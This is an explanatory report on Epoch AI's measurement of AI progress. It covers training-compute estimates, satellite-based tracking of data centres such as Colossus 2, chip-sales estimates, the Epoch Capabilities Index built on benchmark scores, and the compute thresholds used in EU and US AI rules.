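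Company secrecy makes the most recent part of the trend the least certain. In September 2026, an Epoch summary still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parts of the summary were out of date, but Epoch had evidently not published a larger estimate for any closed model released in 2026. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would imply a run of around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Nobody outside the companies can confirm that such a run took place, so the growth rate for 2026 is closer to an extrapolation than a measurement.

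### Whether training compute still tracks capability

In September 2025, Epoch AI reported that a company's largest new model was no longer always its best. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than the one before.

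The reason is that OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model instead of pretraining another very large one. In pretraining, a developer trains a language model to predict text. Post-training then improves the result and increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You suggested that GPT-4.5 had disappointed OpenAI because it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

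Epoch nevertheless judged GPT-5 a large improvement on GPT-4, based on benchmarks. This is awkward for a group that built its reputation on estimating training compute, because ranking OpenAI's models by compute alone would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, but outsiders cannot check this without a published estimate.

Compute for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. Generating each token of an attempt at a problem takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, but the developer may discard most attempts before training. An outsider needs to know the number and length of the attempts, which companies rarely reveal. Epoch's database has a separate field for post-training compute, so users who want a model's total training compute need to check what each figure includes.

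Compute still matters, because a developer with more of it can pretrain a larger model, run more reinforcement learning, or both. Epoch estimates that better methods and data cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of about three each year, so compute figures from different years are not directly comparable. Among models from the same year that were trained in similar ways, a tenfold difference in compute is a useful clue to which is better, though DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3 with about a tenth of the compute.

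A company's final training runs are only part of what it uses compute for. Epoch found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training its released models or running them for users. A small final model may therefore depend on a huge amount of earlier work that isn't recorded in the database. To measure that work, Epoch needs to know how much computing hardware a company can use in total. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed this over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Its hardware drew about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch has to estimate the totals for the other developers, and it helps that large amounts of hardware are visible from space.

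### How the data-centre tracker works

Epoch AI began tracking data centres in 2025 with a list of GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work together. The list now has more than 500 entries. Later that year Epoch launched a tracker of individual AI data centres. Epoch defines an AI data centre as one or more nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometres of each other, that share an owner or operator and contain specialised AI chips. The tracker covered 99 data centres at the end of November 2026.

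Epoch AI often starts its search for a data centre with news reports. Its *Methodology* gives the example of a New York Times report that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Staff searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana. They have also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident, while looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio.

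An AI data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so Epoch checks around it for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators, and a substation connecting it to the electricity grid. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. For details such as the number of fans on a cooling unit, Epoch buys sharper images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

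Permits can provide details that are missing from the images. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number and power of the generators, the owner and the planned buildings. Backup power gives a rough idea of a site's full demand, but some of the largest sites have much less backup than they would need to run at full capacity. Plans also change after a company files them.

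Epoch then estimates how much electricity the computers can use. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a site cannot run more of them than it can cool. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch worked out how the capacity of a cooling unit depends on features such as the number and width of its fans. The calculation is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

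IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). Converting the cooling-water flow listed in a permit gives almost the same capacity.

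Epoch could compare its estimate with a known cooling capacity in only two cases, including Omaha, and both matched closely. In other cases, the cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of a reference value from another source. These results are weaker evidence of accuracy than an independent test would be, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch makes a more cautious claim about its power estimates overall, expecting about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

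Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch first mistook the fans of an air-cooled design at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, which was too much for its size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans, so the cooling-based method does not work on them.

Epoch uses a site's IT power to estimate how many chips it holds. If the owner has not disclosed which chips it uses, Epoch looks at which ones the company was buying and assumes they take about three months to enter service. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including a share of the rest of the server and the network. For servers not made by Nvidia, it assumes this total is 1.74 times the power of the chip alone, so a 100 MW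 site with 1,000-watt chips would hold about 57,000 of them.

The last step converts different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the speed of an Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is the most computing a site could do, regardless of how busy its chips are. Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average.

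### A worked site: Colossus 2

In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image from Epoch showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW. The tracker is most useful in cases like this, where readers would otherwise have only the owner's claim.

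However, Epoch's later estimates for the site rely heavily on figures from its owner, SpaceX. The company published chip numbers and power in its S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public in America. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the stages of construction to images. It assumes that SpaceX's power figures cover only the servers, so it multiplies them by 1.14, Epoch's usual allowance for networking and other equipment, to estimate total IT power.

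| Stage | Total chips | Server power from the filing | Epoch's IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | At least 440,000 | At least 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

Epoch estimated from the images that in June 2026 the site had cooling for about 850 MW and enough electricity for about 900 MW, both a little below the 946 MW Epoch published. These estimates make SpaceX's claim plausible but do not confirm the exact figure. Epoch's capital cost of $35.8 billion is not separate evidence about the site, because Epoch calculated it by multiplying the power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt.

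Epoch AI kept its estimate for Colossus 2 at 946 MW through September and most of November. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked it second, behind a 1,037 MW site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Within three days at the end of November, Epoch raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which made it the largest. Epoch's overview gives no reason for the 32% increase. SpaceXAI may have switched on more chips, since Epoch already expected the site to reach 1,531 MW early in 2027, or Epoch may have corrected its estimate. The difference matters for measuring how fast the site is being built, so a dated explanation next to each revised figure would help.

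SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, and Epoch does not know how they divide it. Deals between AI developers and data centre owners are often secret. Even an exact figure for the site would therefore not show how much compute SpaceXAI has for its own models.

### Chip sales and what the tracker misses

Epoch needs a separate estimate of the world's total AI compute to work out what share is in the data centres it tracks. It released one on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The dataset covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch has since added Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Epoch estimated that companies had sold or delivered more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 GW of power.

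Chip companies mostly do not publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue in their financial reports and divides it among their chips. If a company earned $10 billion from a chip that sold for $25,000 on average, it sold 400,000 of them. If the price estimate is too high, the estimated number of chips will be too low by a similar percentage, and vice versa. Sold chips may also sit in storage until a data centre is ready, so sales can exceed the compute in use.

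Epoch finds from the dataset that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth rate of the compute used in the largest training runs. Longer training explains part of the difference. The rest must come from the largest runs using a growing share of the available chips, which cannot continue indefinitely.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the data centres it tracked held 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller buildings. Epoch generally includes a site only if it will reach about 100 MW when complete, and it leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Its threshold is lower outside the United States, but most of the sites it tracks are American.

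China is the most important gap in Epoch's data centre tracking. Epoch's customs data, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, suggests that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. China's share would be about 1.5 million of 15 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which Epoch studied in detail, has 81,000, or about 5% of China's share.

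Tracking data centres is harder in China, where Epoch AI has no American-style permits to work from and substations, one of the three signs it looks for, are often indoors. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* treats a building as operating when it looks finished and satellite images show coloured streaks at its cooling fans, a sign that the fans were moving when the picture was taken. Staff also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. For the parts still under construction, they used a local government announcement and a reported figure for how full the area's server racks were.

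Guessing the chips correctly also matters more there. Epoch believes Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips and estimates about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, against nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. If a Chinese site of the same size secretly used Nvidia's newest chips, its compute could be two and a half times what Epoch would infer from the power. This is plausible for some sites because American export controls have created a market for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, but trade figures cannot show which data centres received the chips.

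## Combining benchmarks into one capabilities index

Epoch AI collects benchmark scores in a free public database called the Benchmarking Hub. The scores come from AI developers, independent leaderboards and Epoch's own runs of several benchmarks. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and averages the results because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In one case, Epoch's average was 55%, but other testers had published different results. Epoch thought the groups had run the test differently but could not determine how, since testers often don't publish their exact instructions and settings.

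No single benchmark can show progress over many years. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Very hard benchmarks can't distinguish between weaker models. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Models from different years were also often tested on different benchmarks, so their scores cannot be compared directly.

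### The Rosetta Stone method

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to put all these models on one scale. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five authors were on its staff. The method resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for comparing students who have sat different exams. It uses this formula:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

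C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%.

Suppose model A takes two benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1, and scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. The formula then puts A's capability 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. If A's capability is 140, the benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150. Model B takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 150, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the easy one. Without A's scores on both benchmarks, the formula could not place the two models on the same scale.

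Nobody knows the slopes in advance either, so a computer estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They did not give the computer the models' release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability they found over time comes from the scores.

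Slopes vary widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine learning tasks), but a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and only 0.08 for WeirdML. A model needs to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better for separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful for comparing models across a wider range.

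### From the paper to the index

Epoch turned the method into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a regularly updated score that it launched in October 2025, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can recalculate the scores of Google's Gemini models. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, including FrontierMath and older, saturated tests. Epoch told a reader of its LessWrong launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that it includes the older tests because they extend the record back in time.

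The formula does not fix the scale. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum.

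Epoch originally required a model to have results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. It now requires at least four results between 10% and 90%. Results close to 0% or 100% do little to distinguish models, because models with very different capabilities could all get them. The new rule should make scores more reliable, but it may delay the score of a strong new model that gets nearly everything right on most of the benchmarks it has taken.

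On 4 November 2026 Epoch also changed how it calculates the index. Previously, it found the single best-fitting set of values and estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled data. It now uses Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average and an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions are right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch fixes their scores, so other models' intervals describe their position relative to those two.

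### Record scores since GPT-4

Epoch AI published scores as they stood on 1 September 2026, before the change of method. These are some of the models that set a record when they came out:

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
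| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that no later model had led for as long. The uncertainty intervals around scores are often wider than the gaps between leading models. In the September data, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point and a half of one another. Each had an interval of roughly three points on either side, so the index shows that the models were similar but not which was best.

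OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released a few days after Epoch took this data, provides a small test of Epoch's trend line. The line, based on records up to June 2026, predicted that a record-setting model released on 3 September would score 165.3, with a 90% range of 162 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, slightly above the line but well within the range. By mid-November, newer versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places, according to Epoch AI.

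### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models. The best fit put the change in slope at April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 of the paper's units a year before that date and by 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. One unit equals about 24 ECI points, so these rates are roughly 8 and 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used ECI data up to December 2025, gave a similar estimate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

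Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. When the simulated rate of improvement suddenly doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations where progress had been steady, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They had decided to count a speed-up as detected only if the later rate was at least double the earlier one, so the ratio of 1.95 in the real data fell just short. When they added the few models from before 2023, the ratio dropped to 1.7.

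A second Epoch study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), provides better evidence. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following months. The study used four measures of progress: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, an index based on WeirdML, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

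For three of the measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and to all other models. A reasoning model works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The reasoning models were better from the start and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study supports a speed-up but doesn't establish how large it was.

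WeirdML was the exception, with no sign of faster progress. It allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a change. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

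In September 2026, Epoch estimated that scores rose by 14 points a year among record-setting reasoning models, compared with 6 among the non-reasoning models before them. The slower rate is largely due to GPT-4, which scored so high for its time that the record barely rose for a year. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024 with 126.5, only 0.3 points more than GPT-4. A year later GPT-4.5, another non-reasoning model, scored 137.6. The best non-reasoning score rose by about 11 points in that year, much closer to 14 than to 6, so some of the speed-up may have started before reasoning models arrived. That would also help explain why the Rosetta Stone paper dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

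### How fast training methods improve

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate algorithmic progress, which they defined as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. They assumed that:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its training methods. Compute grows as methods improve, so it is hard to tell which of them made a new model better. Comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way isolates the effect of compute. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data for this, and their average k was 0.168. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

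That figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is in the exponent, so a small error in it has a large effect. The yearly improvement is fourfold with the k from Llama 2 and about twentyfold with the lower k from Llama 3.1. Allowing for statistical error as well, the range is from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

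Their other approaches gave widely different estimates. Estimating k from every model with known training compute gave a factor of about 3, but this attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20. Comparing earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute gave anything from 2 to 400. This last approach can go wrong, as it does with GPT-5, which came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were a month's progress, methods would be improving more than 200-million-fold a year.

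All these estimates also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute for small models as for large ones. The paper did not have enough data to check this. Its central estimate is double the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch uses elsewhere, but the evidence is too weak to choose between the two figures.

### What a point means

According to Epoch AI, only differences between models' ECI scores are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year would mean that the time horizon doubles about every four months.

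The EA Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes the idea that equal steps on the ECI represent equal gains in capability. It compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The spacing depends on the assumptions behind the scale, and the essay suggests that the speed-up of 2024 may come from the way people measure AI.

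The Rosetta Stone paper gives this objection some support. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores just as well, so the scores alone don't show which curve is right. This is a bigger problem for the speed-up than for the ranking of models, because stretching the upper part of the scale would keep every model in the same order but could make steady progress look like acceleration. The evidence for a speed-up doesn't depend only on the ECI's spacing, since growth in METR's time horizon, which measures tasks in human working time, also accelerated in 2024. But METR's measure also depends on a limited choice of tasks.

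A high score also does not mean that a model can do a particular job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026, but neither passed when Epoch tested them on its own work.

### Choice of benchmarks and gaps in the data

The index measures only the skills its benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues checked how much the choice of benchmarks matters by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The typical yearly gain hardly changed, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 with all the benchmarks. This shows that no single benchmark drives the trend, but the check can't measure the effect of skills that few or none of the benchmarks cover.

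The main Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 to produce a separate Cyber ECI, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch also publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general score suggests. But Epoch scales these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the main one, so they cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than in other areas.

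Because the code is public, others can use it with their own choice of benchmarks. According to notes on Hugo Bowne's website, Anthropic has adapted it for internal use with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few models have been tested on both the private and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

Gaps in the data affect some models much more than others. In the September data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.8, but its interval ran from 140.5 to 157.8, extending well below and well above GPT-5's score. The interval for GPT-5.1, which came out two months later, was only about two points wide. Epoch prioritises testing the leading models, so the scores of smaller ones tend to be less certain. Specialised models can also score low, even if they are very good at their speciality.

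The method probably overestimates the difficulty of a new benchmark when no model does well on it yet, because nearly all the scores are at the flat bottom of the S-curve. The LessWrong analysis *A benchmark is a sensor* used Epoch's code to plot how precisely a model's ECI can be estimated from its score on each benchmark. The precision depends on the benchmark's slope and difficulty, and on how widely actual scores scatter around the expected ones.

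Companies may report only their models' best results or train the models for well-known tests. Epoch says selective reporting has less effect on the index because Epoch and independent leaderboards publish both good and bad results from their own testing. It acknowledges that training for tests could still inflate some scores. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for tests more aggressively, so those models may be further behind than the index suggests.

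Ho and colleagues tested for both problems. They split 19 recent benchmarks into nine on which at least one of eight large developers had published a result and ten on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap that large about 22% of the time, so it could easily be due to chance. But a test with only 19 benchmarks could also miss a real effect of that size.

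Old scores also change, because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds results. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch listed them at 162.5 and 161.7. Shifts this small don't affect the long-run trend, but they are larger than the gap between the two models, so a comparison of close rivals needs both scores from the same edition of the index.

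### Whether one number is enough

The index assumes that a single quantity accounts for a model's results in everything from geography to programming. Epoch's best argument for this is that models good at one kind of test tend to be good at others. It calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

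Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, than their general score predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tend to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch found that a second factor explained much of the remaining variation in scores. He called it "Claudiness" because it combined strong programming with weaker mathematics and vision, a pattern common in Claude models.

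The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab checked the assumption independently in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which rebuilt the index with more benchmarks and added estimated scores for groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale fit the human scores poorly. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, whereas many models do well on GPQA but poorly on ARC-AGI, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty fits both people and models.

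The lab then gave each model and human group four scores instead of one, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. The four-score version was much better than the single-score version at predicting test results left out of the calculation. The best models outscored every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average adults but were still behind the experts.

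However, the four-score version needs more data than anyone has. The lab's table of results was 6% full, and the calculation did not produce a single set of four skills until the lab added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the rest, and in those four the best models were still behind average adults on abstract puzzles. The single index is easier to estimate and works reasonably well for comparing general-purpose models with one another, but poorly for comparing them with people.

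## How governments and official reports use Epoch's figures

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful AI models have mostly identified them by whether their training compute exceeds a threshold. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will use before training it, because they have to reserve the chips in advance, whereas test scores are not available until the model exists. Outsiders need estimates like Epoch's to tell which models exceed the threshold.

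### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to tell the federal government about the model and their safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
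| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; the largest must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as making biological weapons easier to develop. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, explains that the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it has a similar impact, for example because it has a great many users. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Developers of open-source models are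 exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025, also used the American figure of 10²⁶. It did so to identify "controlled models", according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind those rules. State law still uses the 10²⁶ figure, but neither of the federal rules that used it remains in place.

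### Whether Epoch's data set the numbers

People often claim that these thresholds came from Epoch's data, which is possible given the dates. By late 2023 Epoch had published its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and EU negotiators reached their deal that December. Verdict reported at the time that experts said GPT-4 was the only system over the EU threshold. The EU threshold is a little under half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and the American threshold is nearly five times that estimate.

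But the match is poor evidence that the drafters relied on Epoch's data, because the thresholds are round powers of ten. Any estimate for GPT-4 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would have led to the same two numbers, one below the best model of the day and one above it. SemiAnalysis's July 2023 report also implied about 2 × 10²⁵, so a drafter could have chosen either threshold without using Epoch's database.

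The European Commission says it chose the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations to capture the most advanced models. It cites Epoch only for the cost of a training run that size, and the Epoch article dates from 2024, after the negotiators had settled on the number.

Better evidence comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which advised the EU on how to set and measure the threshold. Two of its four authors, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, were founders of Epoch. The study says the EU "likely" set 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models at the time. If Epoch had supplied the number, Sevilla, its director, would probably not have had to guess why the EU chose it. This doesn't rule out an influence, because a drafter could have used Epoch's public database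 without telling anyone there. The claim that Epoch shaped the thresholds remains unproven, and the documented uses of its figures came after the EU had chosen its number.

AI rules may also have influenced Epoch AI's own work. Its database shares a 10²³ FLOP cut-off with some of these rules. Epoch AI also keeps a separate list of models over 10²⁵ FLOP, and it discusses the AI Act when explaining which versions of a model to count.

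### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. It names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently exclude. Staff reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough chips for training at that scale, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. They then searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weaker models known to be above the threshold, and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

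The total of 33 models is uncertain. Eight have no numerical compute estimate. Epoch includes one of these, OpenAI's o1, because OpenAI had enough chips and probably built it on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. Eleven more have estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ or less. When Epoch tested its benchmark-based method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, and an overestimate of that size would put any of the eleven below the threshold. Four of the eleven, though, have firmer estimates based on the developer's own figures.

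Borderline cases take a lot of judgement. For example, the start-up Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold. Epoch nevertheless put it at 10²⁵ FLOP, reasoning that it must have used at least as much as Inflection-2, a weaker model for which the company had reported that amount. This is a sensible guess for a researcher, but a regulator could hardly impose legal duties based on it. The Act avoids the problem by making developers declare their own compute. An outside count like Epoch's is more useful for planning, such as deciding how many staff a regulator needs.

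Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of models above the higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, to 2030. It first estimated the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the year's other notable models would be distributed below that maximum in roughly the pattern seen from 2010 to 2024, and counted how many models exceeded the threshold.

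| Scenario | Hardware cost of the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models growing 18% a year. It also includes some judgement. Epoch first assumed $300 billion of hardware for the largest run in 2030, then cut this to $200 billion because total electricity demand looked too high. Thirteen Epoch staff gave their own forecasts as a further check.

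The projection for 2030 is probably too low as a count of all models. By then, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about average for a notable model, and Epoch has little data on models that far below the frontier. When it wrote the report, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. Epoch also counts a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count as one model.

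The first model Epoch knew to have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch's median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027. This should be testable very soon, but the companies most likely to have trained these models publish the least about them.

### What growth does to a fixed threshold

If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch estimates it has since 2020, a threshold set at the frontier will be a factor of ten behind it in about 17 months. If the Commission raised the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the change would therefore offset about a year and a half of growth.

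Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, because many had already spent more than $10 million on a training run. He guessed that Mistral, a French developer, had crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with its Mistral Large model. Epoch later estimated that training the model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold.

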